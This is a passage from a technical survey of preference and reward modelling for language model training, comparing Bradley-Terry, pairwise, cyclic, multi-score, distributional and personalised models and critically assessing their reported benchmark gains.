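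The verdict can depend on the order of the answers, which is the main drawback besides the number of passes needed to cover every pair. A language model reads from left to right, so it can use the first answer when processing the second but not the other way round. Developers can shuffle the order during training, but *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* describes the output as still highly asymmetric.

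A simple correction is to run the model in both orders. Let s(A, B) be its output when A comes first, with positive values favouring the first answer. The corrected probability is

P(A preferred to B) = σ( (s(A, B) − s(B, A)) / 2 ).

Suppose the output is 1.4 with A first and −0.2 with B first. Taken alone, the first output means that people prefer A 80% of the time, and the second means they do so 55% of the time. The corrected value is 0.8, or 69%. The model was adding 0.6 in favour of whichever answer came first, and the subtraction removes it. The correction can't remove a bias that is the same in both orders, such as one towards longer answers.

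### Evidence from driving scenes

In *ReinDriveGen*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used this correction in a system that generates videos of unusual driving scenes, such as a car spinning on the spot. To judge how realistic the generated vehicles looked, they trained a pairwise model and a single-score model on the same data.

The video generator works from rough guide images, and its vehicles look worse when it receives fewer guide images. Zhang and colleagues generated each scene with a guide image for every frame, every second frame and every fourth frame. They then cut the same vehicle out of all three versions and paired the pictures, treating the one made with more guide images as the better one. No human raters took part. Both preference models used the same frozen image model to turn each picture into features. The pairwise model compared the features of two pictures, while the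 single-score model rated each picture separately. The pairwise model chose correctly in 95% of test pairs, and the single-score model in 91%.

Cycles can't explain this gap, because the three versions have a fixed order that a single score could reproduce. The result therefore suggests that comparing two things directly can help even when a correct score exists. But part of the gap may come from a limit on the single-score model that ordinary reward models don't have. Its scores had to lie between 0 and 1, so the Bradley-Terry formula could never give a probability above 73%, however obvious the difference.

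To train the video generator, Zhang and colleagues still needed a single number for each video. They generated 16 videos of a scene and compared all 120 pairs for each vehicle in each frame. A video's reward was the share of the other 15 that it beat with a predicted probability above 85%, averaged over vehicles and frames, with larger vehicles counting for more. Because of the threshold, tiny differences between videos add nothing to the reward, whereas dividing by a small standard deviation, as GRPO does, would magnify them. The computation stayed manageable because the large image model processed each picture only once, and only a small network ran for every pair.

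### Giving each answer a vector

The General Preference Model (GPM), which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduced, also processes each answer only once. It gives each answer a vector, which is a list of numbers, and calculates the preference from two vectors. In the simplest version, A has the vector (a₁, a₂), B has the vector (b₁, b₂), and

score(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁, with P(A preferred to B) = σ(score(A, B)).

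Swapping A and B changes only the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry. The two probabilities therefore always add up to 1, and order effects can't arise. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every answer's second number is 1. For example, the vectors (1.2, 1) and (0.4, 1) give a score of 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8.

If both vectors have a length of 1, the score is the sine of the angle from A anticlockwise to B. Three such vectors 120 degrees apart can represent a preference cycle:

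| Answer | Angle | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | (1, 0) |
| B | 120° | (−0.5, 0.866) |
| C | 240° | (−0.5, −0.866) |

The score of A against B is 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5), or 0.866, and σ(0.866) is about 0.70. B against C and C against A give the same result, so each answer beats the next about 70% of the time. The full GPM isn't limited to 70% because it multiplies the score by a factor that depends on the prompt and its training formula divides the score by 0.1.

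Two-dimensional vectors can't represent both this cycle and a fourth answer, D, that beats all three. The sine is positive only between 0 and 180 degrees, so A, B and C would all have to lie in the half-circle anticlockwise from D, but three vectors 120 degrees apart don't fit in a half-circle. The vectors of A, B and C also add up to zero, so D's scores against them add up to zero and can't all be positive. Making D's vector longer wouldn't help, because it would enlarge D's losses as well as its wins.

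This is a serious limitation, because people may have cyclic preferences among three mediocre answers and still agree that a fourth is better than all of them. Adding dimensions can solve the problem, because each extra pair forms a separate plane and the model adds up the scores from all the planes. We can leave the cycle in the first plane and give A, B and C the same vector, (1, 0), in the second. If D has (0, 0) in the first plane and (0, −1) in the second, it scores 1 against each of the others and beats them 73% of the time. In general, vectors with 2k dimensions can represent any preferences among 2k answers.

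*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* presents a theorem that, for any fixed number of dimensions, there is some cycle for which the model cannot represent an answer that beats every member. The example in the proof repeats the same cycle in every plane. A model could represent the same preferences in one plane and keep the others free, so the example shows how training might use up the available planes, not that the preferences are impossible to represent.

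### Adding a score to the vector

The same paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model. It gives each answer both a score and a vector, and predicts

log-odds that people prefer A to B = r(A) − r(B) + c(A, B),

where r is an ordinary score and c(A, B) is a GPM score. Suppose A, B and C keep the vectors above and each have a score of 0, while D has a score of 2. The cycle stays at 70%. The cyclic term between two vectors of length 1 is never below −1, so D beats each of the others at least 73% of the time, wherever its vector points. The model still processes each answer once.

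The design rests on a result from game theory. Any set of log-odds splits in exactly one way into a difference between scores and a remainder that averages zero for each answer. An answer's score is its average log-odds against all the answers, counting 0 against itself. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each 70% of the time, so that the log-odds are 0.85 for each pair. The scores are then about 0.56, 0 and −0.56. These predict log-odds of 0.56 for A over B and for B over C, which is 0.28 too low, and 1.13 for A over C, which is 0.28 too high. The remainder is a small cycle, so a cyclic term can improve the fit even when, as here, the majority preferences follow a consistent order.

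The split is exact only if the vectors average zero. In a trained hybrid with two-dimensional vectors, the average was about (0.13, −0.51) instead of the target (0, 0), and the greatest possible length is 1. The "cyclic" term had apparently learned part of the ranking as well, so its size can't be used to measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

### Tests on artificial cycles

Both papers tested their models on artificial cycles, in which the quality that decides the winner changes from pair to pair. The ratings came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model rated answers for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The preference models received only the winner of each pair, not the quality that decided it. Each quality alone gave a consistent ranking, so these cycles don't show how often people have cyclic preferences.

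*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reports results for four such datasets, with between 216 and 363 examples each. The GPM predicted 100% of the preferences in all four. The Bradley-Terry models predicted 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%, which the paper compares with the 50% expected from guessing. A fairer comparison is 67%, the most a single score can achieve, because any ranking of three answers can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle. Three of the four Bradley-Terry models were close to that limit.

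*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* added a fourth answer rated higher than the other three on all the chosen qualities. Of the six pairs in each set of four answers, three include this best answer and three form the cycle. All the models started at about 50% accuracy and rose to about 75% once they had learned to recognise the best answer, because they then got its three pairs right and about half of the others. The hybrid reached this stage faster than a four-dimensional GPM and finished with higher accuracy. A two-dimensional GPM failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry. A single-score model could get at most five of the six pairs right, or 83%.

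### Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained all three kinds of model on the same 80,000 ordinary comparisons and evaluated them on RewardBench 2. The table shows average scores for models built on language models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Preference model | 2B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| GPM, two dimensions | 55.32 | 70.08 |
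| GPM, four dimensions | 56.40 | 69.69 |
| Hybrid, two dimensions and a score | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| Hybrid, four dimensions and a score | 57.12 | 70.67 |

The GPM did no better than Bradley-Terry on the 8B model, and the best hybrid gained 0.85 points. Each of these averages has a sampling error of about 1.2 points. Comparing models on the same prompts removes some of that error, but a gain of 0.85 could still easily be due to chance. The 1.7-point gain on the 2B model is stronger evidence.

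The detailed results don't show a clear cause either. The best 8B hybrid beat Bradley-Terry by about four points on factuality and on focus, but scored more than four points lower on mathematics. On questions with several right answers, a result the researchers highlight, it scored 74.51% against 73.53%. All the reported scores in that domain are multiples of 1/102, so this is a difference of one question. Small changes to the design also mattered as much as the choice of model. Removing the requirement that vectors have length 1 raised the four-dimensional 8B hybrid from 70.67 to 71.25, above every version in the table, but lowered the two-dimensional one from 70.95 to 69.98.

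Earlier results on the original RewardBench looked much better for pairwise models. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reported 74.9% for a 2B Bradley-Terry model, 80.3% for a two-dimensional GPM and 82.3% for a six-dimensional one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* later trained its own versions from the same language model and reported 79.8% for Bradley-Terry and 81.0% for the two-dimensional GPM. The gap fell from more than 5 points to 1.2, mainly because Bradley-Terry scored higher, so most of the original gain came from a weak Bradley-Terry baseline. One possible reason is that the later paper also divided the Bradley-Terry scores by 0.1 in training, a setting that the earlier paper lists only for the GPM. On the 8B model, the gap was below one point in both papers.

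### Training a policy on win rates

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an algorithm for the Nash objective. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt, five in the experiments below.
2. A preference model compares every pair of these answers.
3. Each answer receives its average probability of beating the group, which estimates its win rate against the current policy.
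4. Training makes answers with a win rate above 50% more likely and the rest less likely.

The fourth step minimises

( log( π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) − η · (w(y) − 1/2) )²,

where π_t is the policy at the start of the round, w(y) is the answer's estimated win rate, and η sets the size of the step. If η is 1 and an answer wins 60% of the time, training tries to multiply its probability by e^0.1, or about 1.11. The new policy then becomes the opponent for the next round.

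In the 70% cycle, a policy might give A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Against this policy, A wins 52% of the time, B 44% and C 54%. C does best because it beats A, the most common answer. With η at 1, one exact update changes the policy to about 51% A, 28% B and 21% C. If C became common, B would start to gain because it beats C, so the policy tends to circle around the equal mixture, which is the Nash solution. The mathematical guarantee covers the average of the policies from all rounds, and the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. The experiments ran three rounds and evaluated the policy from each round, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to them.

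Munos and colleagues' own algorithm, Nash-MD, also keeps the policy close to the starting model π₀. According to Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Nash-MD and several later algorithms all aim for the same policy π\*, in which

π\*(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( w\*(y) / β ),

where w\*(y) is the win rate of answer y against π\* itself. This is the formula behind DPO with a win rate in place of the reward. The training signal is therefore still one number per answer. Horwitz and colleagues object that this average hides disagreement, because an answer that half of people love and half hate can have the same win rate as one that everybody finds acceptable. They propose giving more weight to bad outcomes, and report better safety results with no significant loss in overall win rate.

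SPPO needs the probability that one answer in a pair is preferred to the other, and a Bradley-Terry model can supply it as σ(r(A) − r(B)) for answer A over answer B. Researchers can therefore change either the preference model or the algorithm while keeping the other fixed.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tested SPPO alongside a closely related algorithm, general preference optimisation (GPO), which replaces an answer's average probability of winning with its average log-odds of winning. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares its answers with those of GPT-4-turbo. The benchmark reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. The starting policy scored about 23% on both. The table gives the results after the third round.

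| Preference model | Algorithm | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B Bradley-Terry | SPPO | 42.1% | 40.0% | 2,136 |
| 2B GPM | SPPO | 45.6% | 36.1% | 2,498 |
| 2B Bradley-Terry | GPO | 44.2% | 42.2% | 2,151 |
| 2B GPM | GPO | 48.3% | 37.7% | 2,582 |
| 8B Bradley-Terry | SPPO | 40.9% | 42.6% | 1,948 |
| 8B GPM | SPPO | 41.6% | 39.5% | 2,385 |
| 8B Bradley-Terry | GPO | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
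| 8B GPM | GPO | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |

In all 12 comparisons across the three rounds, the GPM produced a higher ordinary win rate and longer answers than Bradley-Terry. In 10 of them, it produced a lower length-controlled win rate. The researchers suggest that the GPM may favour answers for being thorough, but the results fit a simpler explanation, that it rewarded length. When they adjusted GPO for length and trained for one round, the two preference models produced nearly equal length-controlled win rates, 45.55% and 45.51%. The policy with the longest answers scored 7.54 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marks out of 10. The starting policy scored 8.03, and the matching policy trained with Bradley-Terry scored 8.26.

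The Bradley-Terry rows also compare GPO with SPPO, which trains on win rates. With Bradley-Terry scores, an answer's average log-odds against the group is its own score minus the group's mean score, so GPO becomes ordinary reward maximisation with a KL penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy. It beat SPPO on the length-controlled measure in five of six comparisons. Part of the advantage may come from larger steps, because log-odds are always at least four times as far from zero as the matching probability is from 50%. Even so, these results provide no evidence that training on win rates works better than training on the reward.

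### Separating the preference model from the algorithm

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* added the hybrid to the comparison. The policy was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and the GPM and the hybrid used four-dimensional vectors. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and win rates on Arena-Hard after three rounds, with preference models of two sizes.

| Training | AlpacaEval, 2B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Arena-Hard, 2B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
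|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 33.1% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| SPPO with Bradley-Terry | 40.1% | 40.6% | 40.9% | 43.7% |
| SPPO with GPM | 40.3% | 41.1% | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| SPPO with hybrid | 43.0% | 40.6% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Changing weights with hybrid | 44.8% | 41.9% | 46.8% | 44.7% |

Most of the improvement came from SPPO training itself rather than from the hybrid model. SPPO with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model added about 7 points on AlpacaEval and 11 to 14 on Arena-Hard. Replacing Bradley-Terry with the hybrid added another 2.9 points on AlpacaEval and 2.7 on Arena-Hard with the 2B models, but only 0.1 and 0.9 with the 8B models. The 2B hybrid also produced a better policy on AlpacaEval than the 8B hybrid, despite scoring more than 13 points lower on RewardBench 2. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that benchmark accuracy is a weak predictor of training results.

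The last row of the table uses a version of SPPO that changes the hybrid's two parts from round to round. In round t it multiplies the score difference by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic term by 1 − 1/√t:

| Round | Weight on the score difference | Weight on the cyclic term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

The first round therefore doesn't use the cyclic term. It gave a better policy on AlpacaEval than SPPO with Bradley-Terry, by 3.0 points with the 2B models and 1.0 with the 8B models. That advantage can't come from representing cycles during policy training. It may come from doubling the score, or from the hybrid learning a better score because both parts were trained together. Leaving out the cyclic term also slightly improved the first-round results on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, it lowered the result with the 2B hybrid from 39.3% to 36.7% and made little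 difference with the 8B hybrid.

Reversing the schedule, so that the first round used only the cyclic term, lowered the final result with the 8B hybrid from 41.9% to 38.7%. Constant weights gave 40.6%. The researchers conclude that a policy should learn general quality before finer, cyclic preferences. The results are equally consistent with the view that the score contains most of the useful information.

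Language models judged all these policies. As a check, one person compared 500 pairs of AlpacaEval answers and agreed with the judge on 88% of them. This supports the judge's reliability, but AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so a win rate near 40% has a sampling error of about 1.7 points. Many of the differences between preference models are smaller than that.

### Whether the gains fit the theory

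RewardBench 2 can't measure the benefit of representing cycles, because a single score could in principle rank every right answer above every wrong one. Any gain there must have another source, such as the way the extra outputs affect training. The driving-scene result also supports the view that gains can come from something other than representing cycles, since the pairwise model did better on data with a fixed order.

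Theory also predicts small gains when preferences nearly fit a score. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) measure the misfit as the largest error left when the best possible scores are used to predict preferences. They prove that, with a KL penalty, the Nash policy approaches the policy from ordinary reward maximisation as this error shrinks, where an answer's reward is its average preference over the starting model's answers. They also propose a method that repeatedly replaces an answer with one that people tend to prefer, and show that its policy is close to the ordinary one when the error is small.

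In Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena, single scores described the votes very well, which suggests that they fit human preferences closely in practice. If ordinary training data are similar, even a preference model that handles cycles perfectly would do very little better than a single-score model. The benchmark results are consistent with this, and the much larger gains on artificial cycles show only that the models work as designed.

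The training experiments leave the Nash objective largely untested. The objective concerns how a policy performs against every possible rival, but AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard each compare the trained policy with one fixed rival. A direct test would train a series of rivals to beat each policy and report that policy's worst result. It would also need questions on which people's preferences form cycles, because a policy trained on a single score should be easiest to beat on those questions.

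## Experiments with several scores or a range of scores per answer

Pairwise models keep more information than a single-score model by processing two answers together. Another approach gives each answer several scores, one for each quality, or a range of scores that reflects how much people disagree about it. PPO and GRPO still need one number per answer, so the scores have to be combined, with weights set by a person or a fitted network.

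### Separate scores for separate qualities

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a model that predicts 19 ratings for each answer, including helpfulness, truthfulness, safety, verbosity and the readability of code. The training ratings came from eight public datasets with different judges. For example, about 200 people in the United States rated the answers in one dataset, and GPT-4 rated those in another. The researchers therefore kept similar qualities from different datasets separate and put all the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

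The model consists of an existing Bradley-Terry reward model with 8 billion parameters, which is kept frozen, and an added layer that computes the 19 scores from its hidden state. A small gating network computes 19 weights from the prompt, which are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum of the 19 scores.

Suppose there are only two qualities. Answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and answer B scores 0.5 and 0.9. On a mathematics question, the gating network might give helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1, so A wins by 0.84 to 0.54. On a question about dangerous chemicals, the weights might be 0.3 and 0.7, so B wins by 0.78 to 0.48.

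The gating network learns these weights from ordinary comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The weight on safety is therefore whatever best predicts the choices in the training data, not a value someone has specified.

Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity, so a weighted sum of them would have rewarded long answers. Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This removes the correlation on average, but the adjusted scores could still favour long answers for some kinds of prompt.

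ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original RewardBench, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model inside it and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. Its accuracy on reasoning rose from 86.4% to 97.3%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. Because the Bradley-Terry model was frozen, its hidden state must already have contained the information behind these gains. But the new layers also learned from a lot of extra data, and the researchers didn't test a single-score layer trained on the same data, or fixed weights. Scoring separate qualities may therefore account for only part of the gains. The researchers also didn't train a policy against ArmoRM.

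The weights depend on the prompt, not the answer. According to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, the direction in the hidden state that earns a high score varies from prompt to prompt. For any one prompt, ArmoRM is an ordinary single-score model and can't represent a preference cycle. Its practical advantage is that developers can see which quality raised a score and change the weights if they disagree.

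### Harm as a limit

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) sets a limit on harm instead of using a weighted sum, in which enough helpfulness can make up for any amount of harm. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Splitting the question made them agree more often, 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

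The helpfulness rankings train a Bradley-Terry reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, C, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. Comparisons alone leave the zero point of a score open, and a limit on such a score would mean nothing. The safety labels solve this by adding a term to the loss for each answer,

−log σ(s · C(x, y)),

where s is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. A positive cost then means that the answer is probably unsafe. The policy's objective is to

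maximise the average of R(x, y), subject to: the average of C(x, y) + d ≤ 0,

where the averages run over prompts and the policy's answers, and d is a safety margin that the developers choose. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but settled for an average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter condition.

To enforce the limit, training uses R(x, y) − λ · C(x, y) as the reward. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The training signal is still one number, but the weight on harm changes as the policy changes.

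A weighted sum and a limit can choose differently between two answers:

| | Reward | Cost | Reward − 0.5 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 3 |

With a fixed weight of 0.5 on cost, A wins. Limiting every answer's cost to zero rules A out, so B wins. Limiting the average cost instead lets a policy give both answers. When d is 0, it can give A up to half the time, because B's negative cost offsets A's positive one. When d is 1.6, it can give A at most 10% of the time.

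As in the example of the 5% limit on harm, the right fixed weight would produce the same policy, but it is hard to guess in advance. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and the KL penalty's constant is 0.5. The trained model gives A half the time with a weight of 1, 10% of the time with a weight of about 1.27, and almost never with a weight of 2. Safe RLHF finds the weight during training.

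Dai and colleagues compared their method with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. In GPT-4 evaluations, none of the weights matched the method on helpfulness and harmlessness together. Weights of 1 and 2 did best, but the researchers tested none between them, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap.

Over three rounds of Safe RLHF training, the share of answers that people marked as harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. The constraint wasn't the only cause, because from the second round researchers added prompts that had led the previous model to give harmful answers. In a more direct comparison using only the first round's answers, ordinary RLHF with one overall preference made the policy clearly more helpful but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did.

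The limit's reliability depends on the cost model, which classified 85% to 96% of answers correctly in the three rounds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also points out that the trained policy isn't guaranteed to meet the limit, and proposes a version with a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists other variants that constrain the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, or build the limit into a DPO-like method.

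### Training one score and several scores together

Good ratings of several qualities are scarcer than choices between two answers, so multi-score models often have less training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train on both kinds of data at once. One language model feeds two output layers, one for a Bradley-Terry score and one for a predicted rating of each quality. Training minimises the sum of the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons and the squared error on the ratings.

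The comparisons and the ratings can come from different prompts. Afterwards, developers can use the Bradley-Terry score, the mean of the ratings, or an average of the two.

Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested whether this reduces over-optimisation on prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data. They trained reward models with 2 billion parameters on one collection of prompts and used them on another, both for PPO and for picking the best of up to 405 answers. They used a larger reward model, trained on the second collection, as a proxy for real quality.

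Earlier remedies helped with either answer selection or PPO, but not both. ODIN, which separates quality from length, selected slightly better answers, but quality fell during PPO. GRM, which also trains the reward model to generate text, improved quality during PPO but selected worse answers. Training a single-score model and a multi-score model separately and averaging them improved quality steadily during PPO, but selected worse answers than the single-score model alone because the multi-score model was weak. Training the two jointly gave the best results in both settings.

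When the reward models used a stronger base model with 7 billion parameters, neither the ordinary Bradley-Terry model nor GRM showed clear over-optimisation on the unfamiliar prompts, although joint training still did better.

The Bradley-Terry score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the ratings, so the extra scores helped mainly by improving what the shared language model learned, and developers could ignore them after training. Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. Under their assumptions, a high Bradley-Terry score guarantees a minimum average rating. The guarantee may be weak, because the minimum is reduced by a constant of unknown size, and an average can hide a very low rating on one quality. The stand-in for real quality was also a single-score model, so the experiment can't show whether several scores capture anything that a single score misses.

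Joint training also raised benchmark scores. With a 7-billion-parameter model and the smaller datasets, the mean of the ratings scored 79.9 on RewardBench, up from 66.0 for a model trained on ratings alone. Much of this could come from the 40,000 extra comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also highlight a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 89.0, ahead of a 70-billion-parameter model at 88.8, but a gap of 0.2 is well within the sampling error. A more useful result is that their 8-billion-parameter model equalled ArmoRM, at 90.4, with 20,000 rated answers instead of about 585,000. (This average leaves out a category that the ArmoRM paper included, so ArmoRM's score is higher here.)

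### A range of scores for each answer

Ratings of separate qualities help only if developers know which qualities matter and collect labels for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved the link between single-score models and the Borda count, designed distributional preference learning for cases where the data don't record the reason for a disagreement. The method needs only ordinary comparisons.

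In one version, the model returns a mean μ and a variance v for each answer, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(v(A) + v(B)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.25, people choose A 92% of the time. If A's variance is 4 instead, they choose it only 69% of the time. A disputed answer loses to weak answers, and beats strong ones, more often than its mean would suggest, and training can detect this pattern over many comparisons.

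In the other version, the model assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. It can even represent mild preference cycles. Suppose answer A scores 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B scores 1, 6 or 8, and C scores 3, 5 or 7. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 56% of the time. The cycle disappears if developers reduce each answer's range of scores to one number.

The variance describes disagreement in the feedback, so it doesn't shrink to zero as more data is collected. A model can also be uncertain because it has seen too little data. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) represents both kinds of uncertainty, but its model still combines its uncertain factors into one Bradley-Terry score.

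Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on a dataset from Anthropic in which people judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They removed the labels showing which criterion applied to each pair. To check whether the mixing showed up in the models' scores, they measured r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers instead of disagreement about the same answer. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture. For the model with a set of values, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models had their lowest r² on the mixture, but the first model's r² on the mixture was the same as the second's on the harmlessness data alone. The measure is therefore useful for comparing datasets with the same model, but not as a fixed threshold for detecting mixed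 data.

They then used jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each prompt came with a safe answer and a harmful one. The table shows how often each model scored the harmful answer higher, and how often it predicted people's choices on ordinary helpfulness data.

| Preference model | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
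|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, using the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, using the 1% point | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Set of values, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Set of values, using the 1% point | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The 1% point is the score that an answer has a 1% chance of falling below. For the answers above with means of 1 and 0 and variances of 4 and 0.25, the 1% points are about −3.7 and −1.2, so the answer with the lower mean ranks higher by this measure. A harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt tends to score well for helpfulness but badly by the other standard, which gives it a high variance and a low 1% point.

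The gain came from using the predicted range cautiously, since both models did worse than the single-score model when they used the mean. All the rates in the table are consistent with a test set of 187 pairs, on which the drop from 25.1% to 20.3% would be only nine pairs and the drop to 13.4% would be 22. The researchers scored fixed pairs of answers and didn't train a policy, so a policy might still find harmful answers with a low variance.

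Caution can also penalise the wrong answers. In the Pell Grant example, showing the information has a higher average value than leaving it out, but its 1st percentile is −1, the loss to high-income users, while leaving it out scores 0. High variance shows that people disagree, but it can't be used to decide whose view should count.

### Keeping groups of raters apart

If developers know who made each comparison, they can fit a separate reward model to each group of people. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this without knowing the groups in advance. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats. The method also requires enough comparisons from each rater and a guess at the number of groups.

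The policy then aims to do as well as possible for the worst-off group:

maximise over π: [ the minimum over groups u of the average of r_u(x, y) ] − β · KL(π, π₀).

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and uses that group's reward model for a PPO update.

To show the need for this, Chakraborty and colleagues trained one reward model on choices from two groups simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted the first group's choices 66.8% of the time and the second group's 70.4% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, accuracy for the second fell to 42.0%, which is worse than guessing.

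The MaxMin-RLHF paper also had GPT-4 play each group and measured how often it preferred a policy's answers to the starting model's. On one pair of groups, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% and 60.0% of comparisons, while a single reward trained on the ten-to-one data won 55.1% and 45.1%. But MaxMin-RLHF was trained on groups of equal size, and a single reward trained on equal groups won 56.0% and 52.0%. On the two other pairs of groups, the lower of this single reward's two win rates was 1 to 3 points below MaxMin-RLHF's lower rate. With 50 test prompts, differences that small may be noise.

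Finding the worst-off group also requires comparing scores between groups, and Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero point. In the Pell Grant example, suppose each group's score for leaving the information out is 0. Showing it gives the high-income group −1, so the worst-off group's score is highest when the chatbot never shows it. Subtracting 20 from both of the low-income group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but leaving the information out now gives that group −20, so the best policy shows it about 95% of the time. Developers therefore have to decide what counts as zero for each group, and this decision can determine which policy is best.

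### One set of weights per person

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, go further and give each user a personal reward. Everyone shares the same few base scores, and user i has a list of weights:

r_i(x, y) = λ_i1 · φ_1(x, y) + … + λ_iJ · φ_J(x, y).

Unlike ArmoRM's weights, these weights can be negative, so the model can represent both a user who likes long or formal answers and one who dislikes them. The model learns the base scores from comparisons, without anyone naming them in advance. For a new user, it keeps the base scores fixed and fits only the weights, from 10 to 20 choices. It picks the questions where its predictions of the user's choices are least certain, which worked as well with 15 choices as random questions did with more than 40. *LoRe* (2025) uses the same structure. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward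 Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) adds a range of possible weights for each user, because a few choices leave the weights uncertain.

The main obstacle is that learning the base scores requires several people to judge the same pairs of answers, and most datasets don't have this overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore relied mostly on users simulated by language models.

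They tested the result on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 choices to set the weights, then compared 15 personalised answers with GPT-4o's default answers, without knowing that the task had changed. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some of this gain could come from changes that nearly everyone likes, rather than from personalisation. Showing each volunteer answers personalised for someone else would have separated the two effects.

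*PRISM-X* (2026) tested personalised models on real users and found that they did better than a model tuned on a diverse population, but by a "surprisingly small" margin. It also found that GPT-4o predicted a person's individual judgements much less accurately than the person's own repeated answers did. This weakens the evidence from simulated users, including the evidence for MaxMin-RLHF. The best frontier model stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain of *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of user-specific preferences.

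### Where the scores become one number

The methods need different labels and give different people control over the weights.

| Method | Extra labels | What sets the weights | Step at which one number remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Ratings of each quality | A gating network fitted to comparisons | The preference model's output |
| Safe RLHF | Two rankings and a safety label | The developers' limit on harm, through λ | The training signal |
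| Joint training | Ratings of some answers | None needed if developers use only the Bradley-Terry score | The preference model's output |
| Distributional preference learning | None | The developers' choice of mean or low point | After the output, before training or selection |
| MaxMin-RLHF | The identity of each rater | All weight goes to the worst-off group | The training signal |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Rater identities, shared pairs, and 10 to 20 choices per new user | Each user's own choices | A personal score, when the model generates or selects answers |

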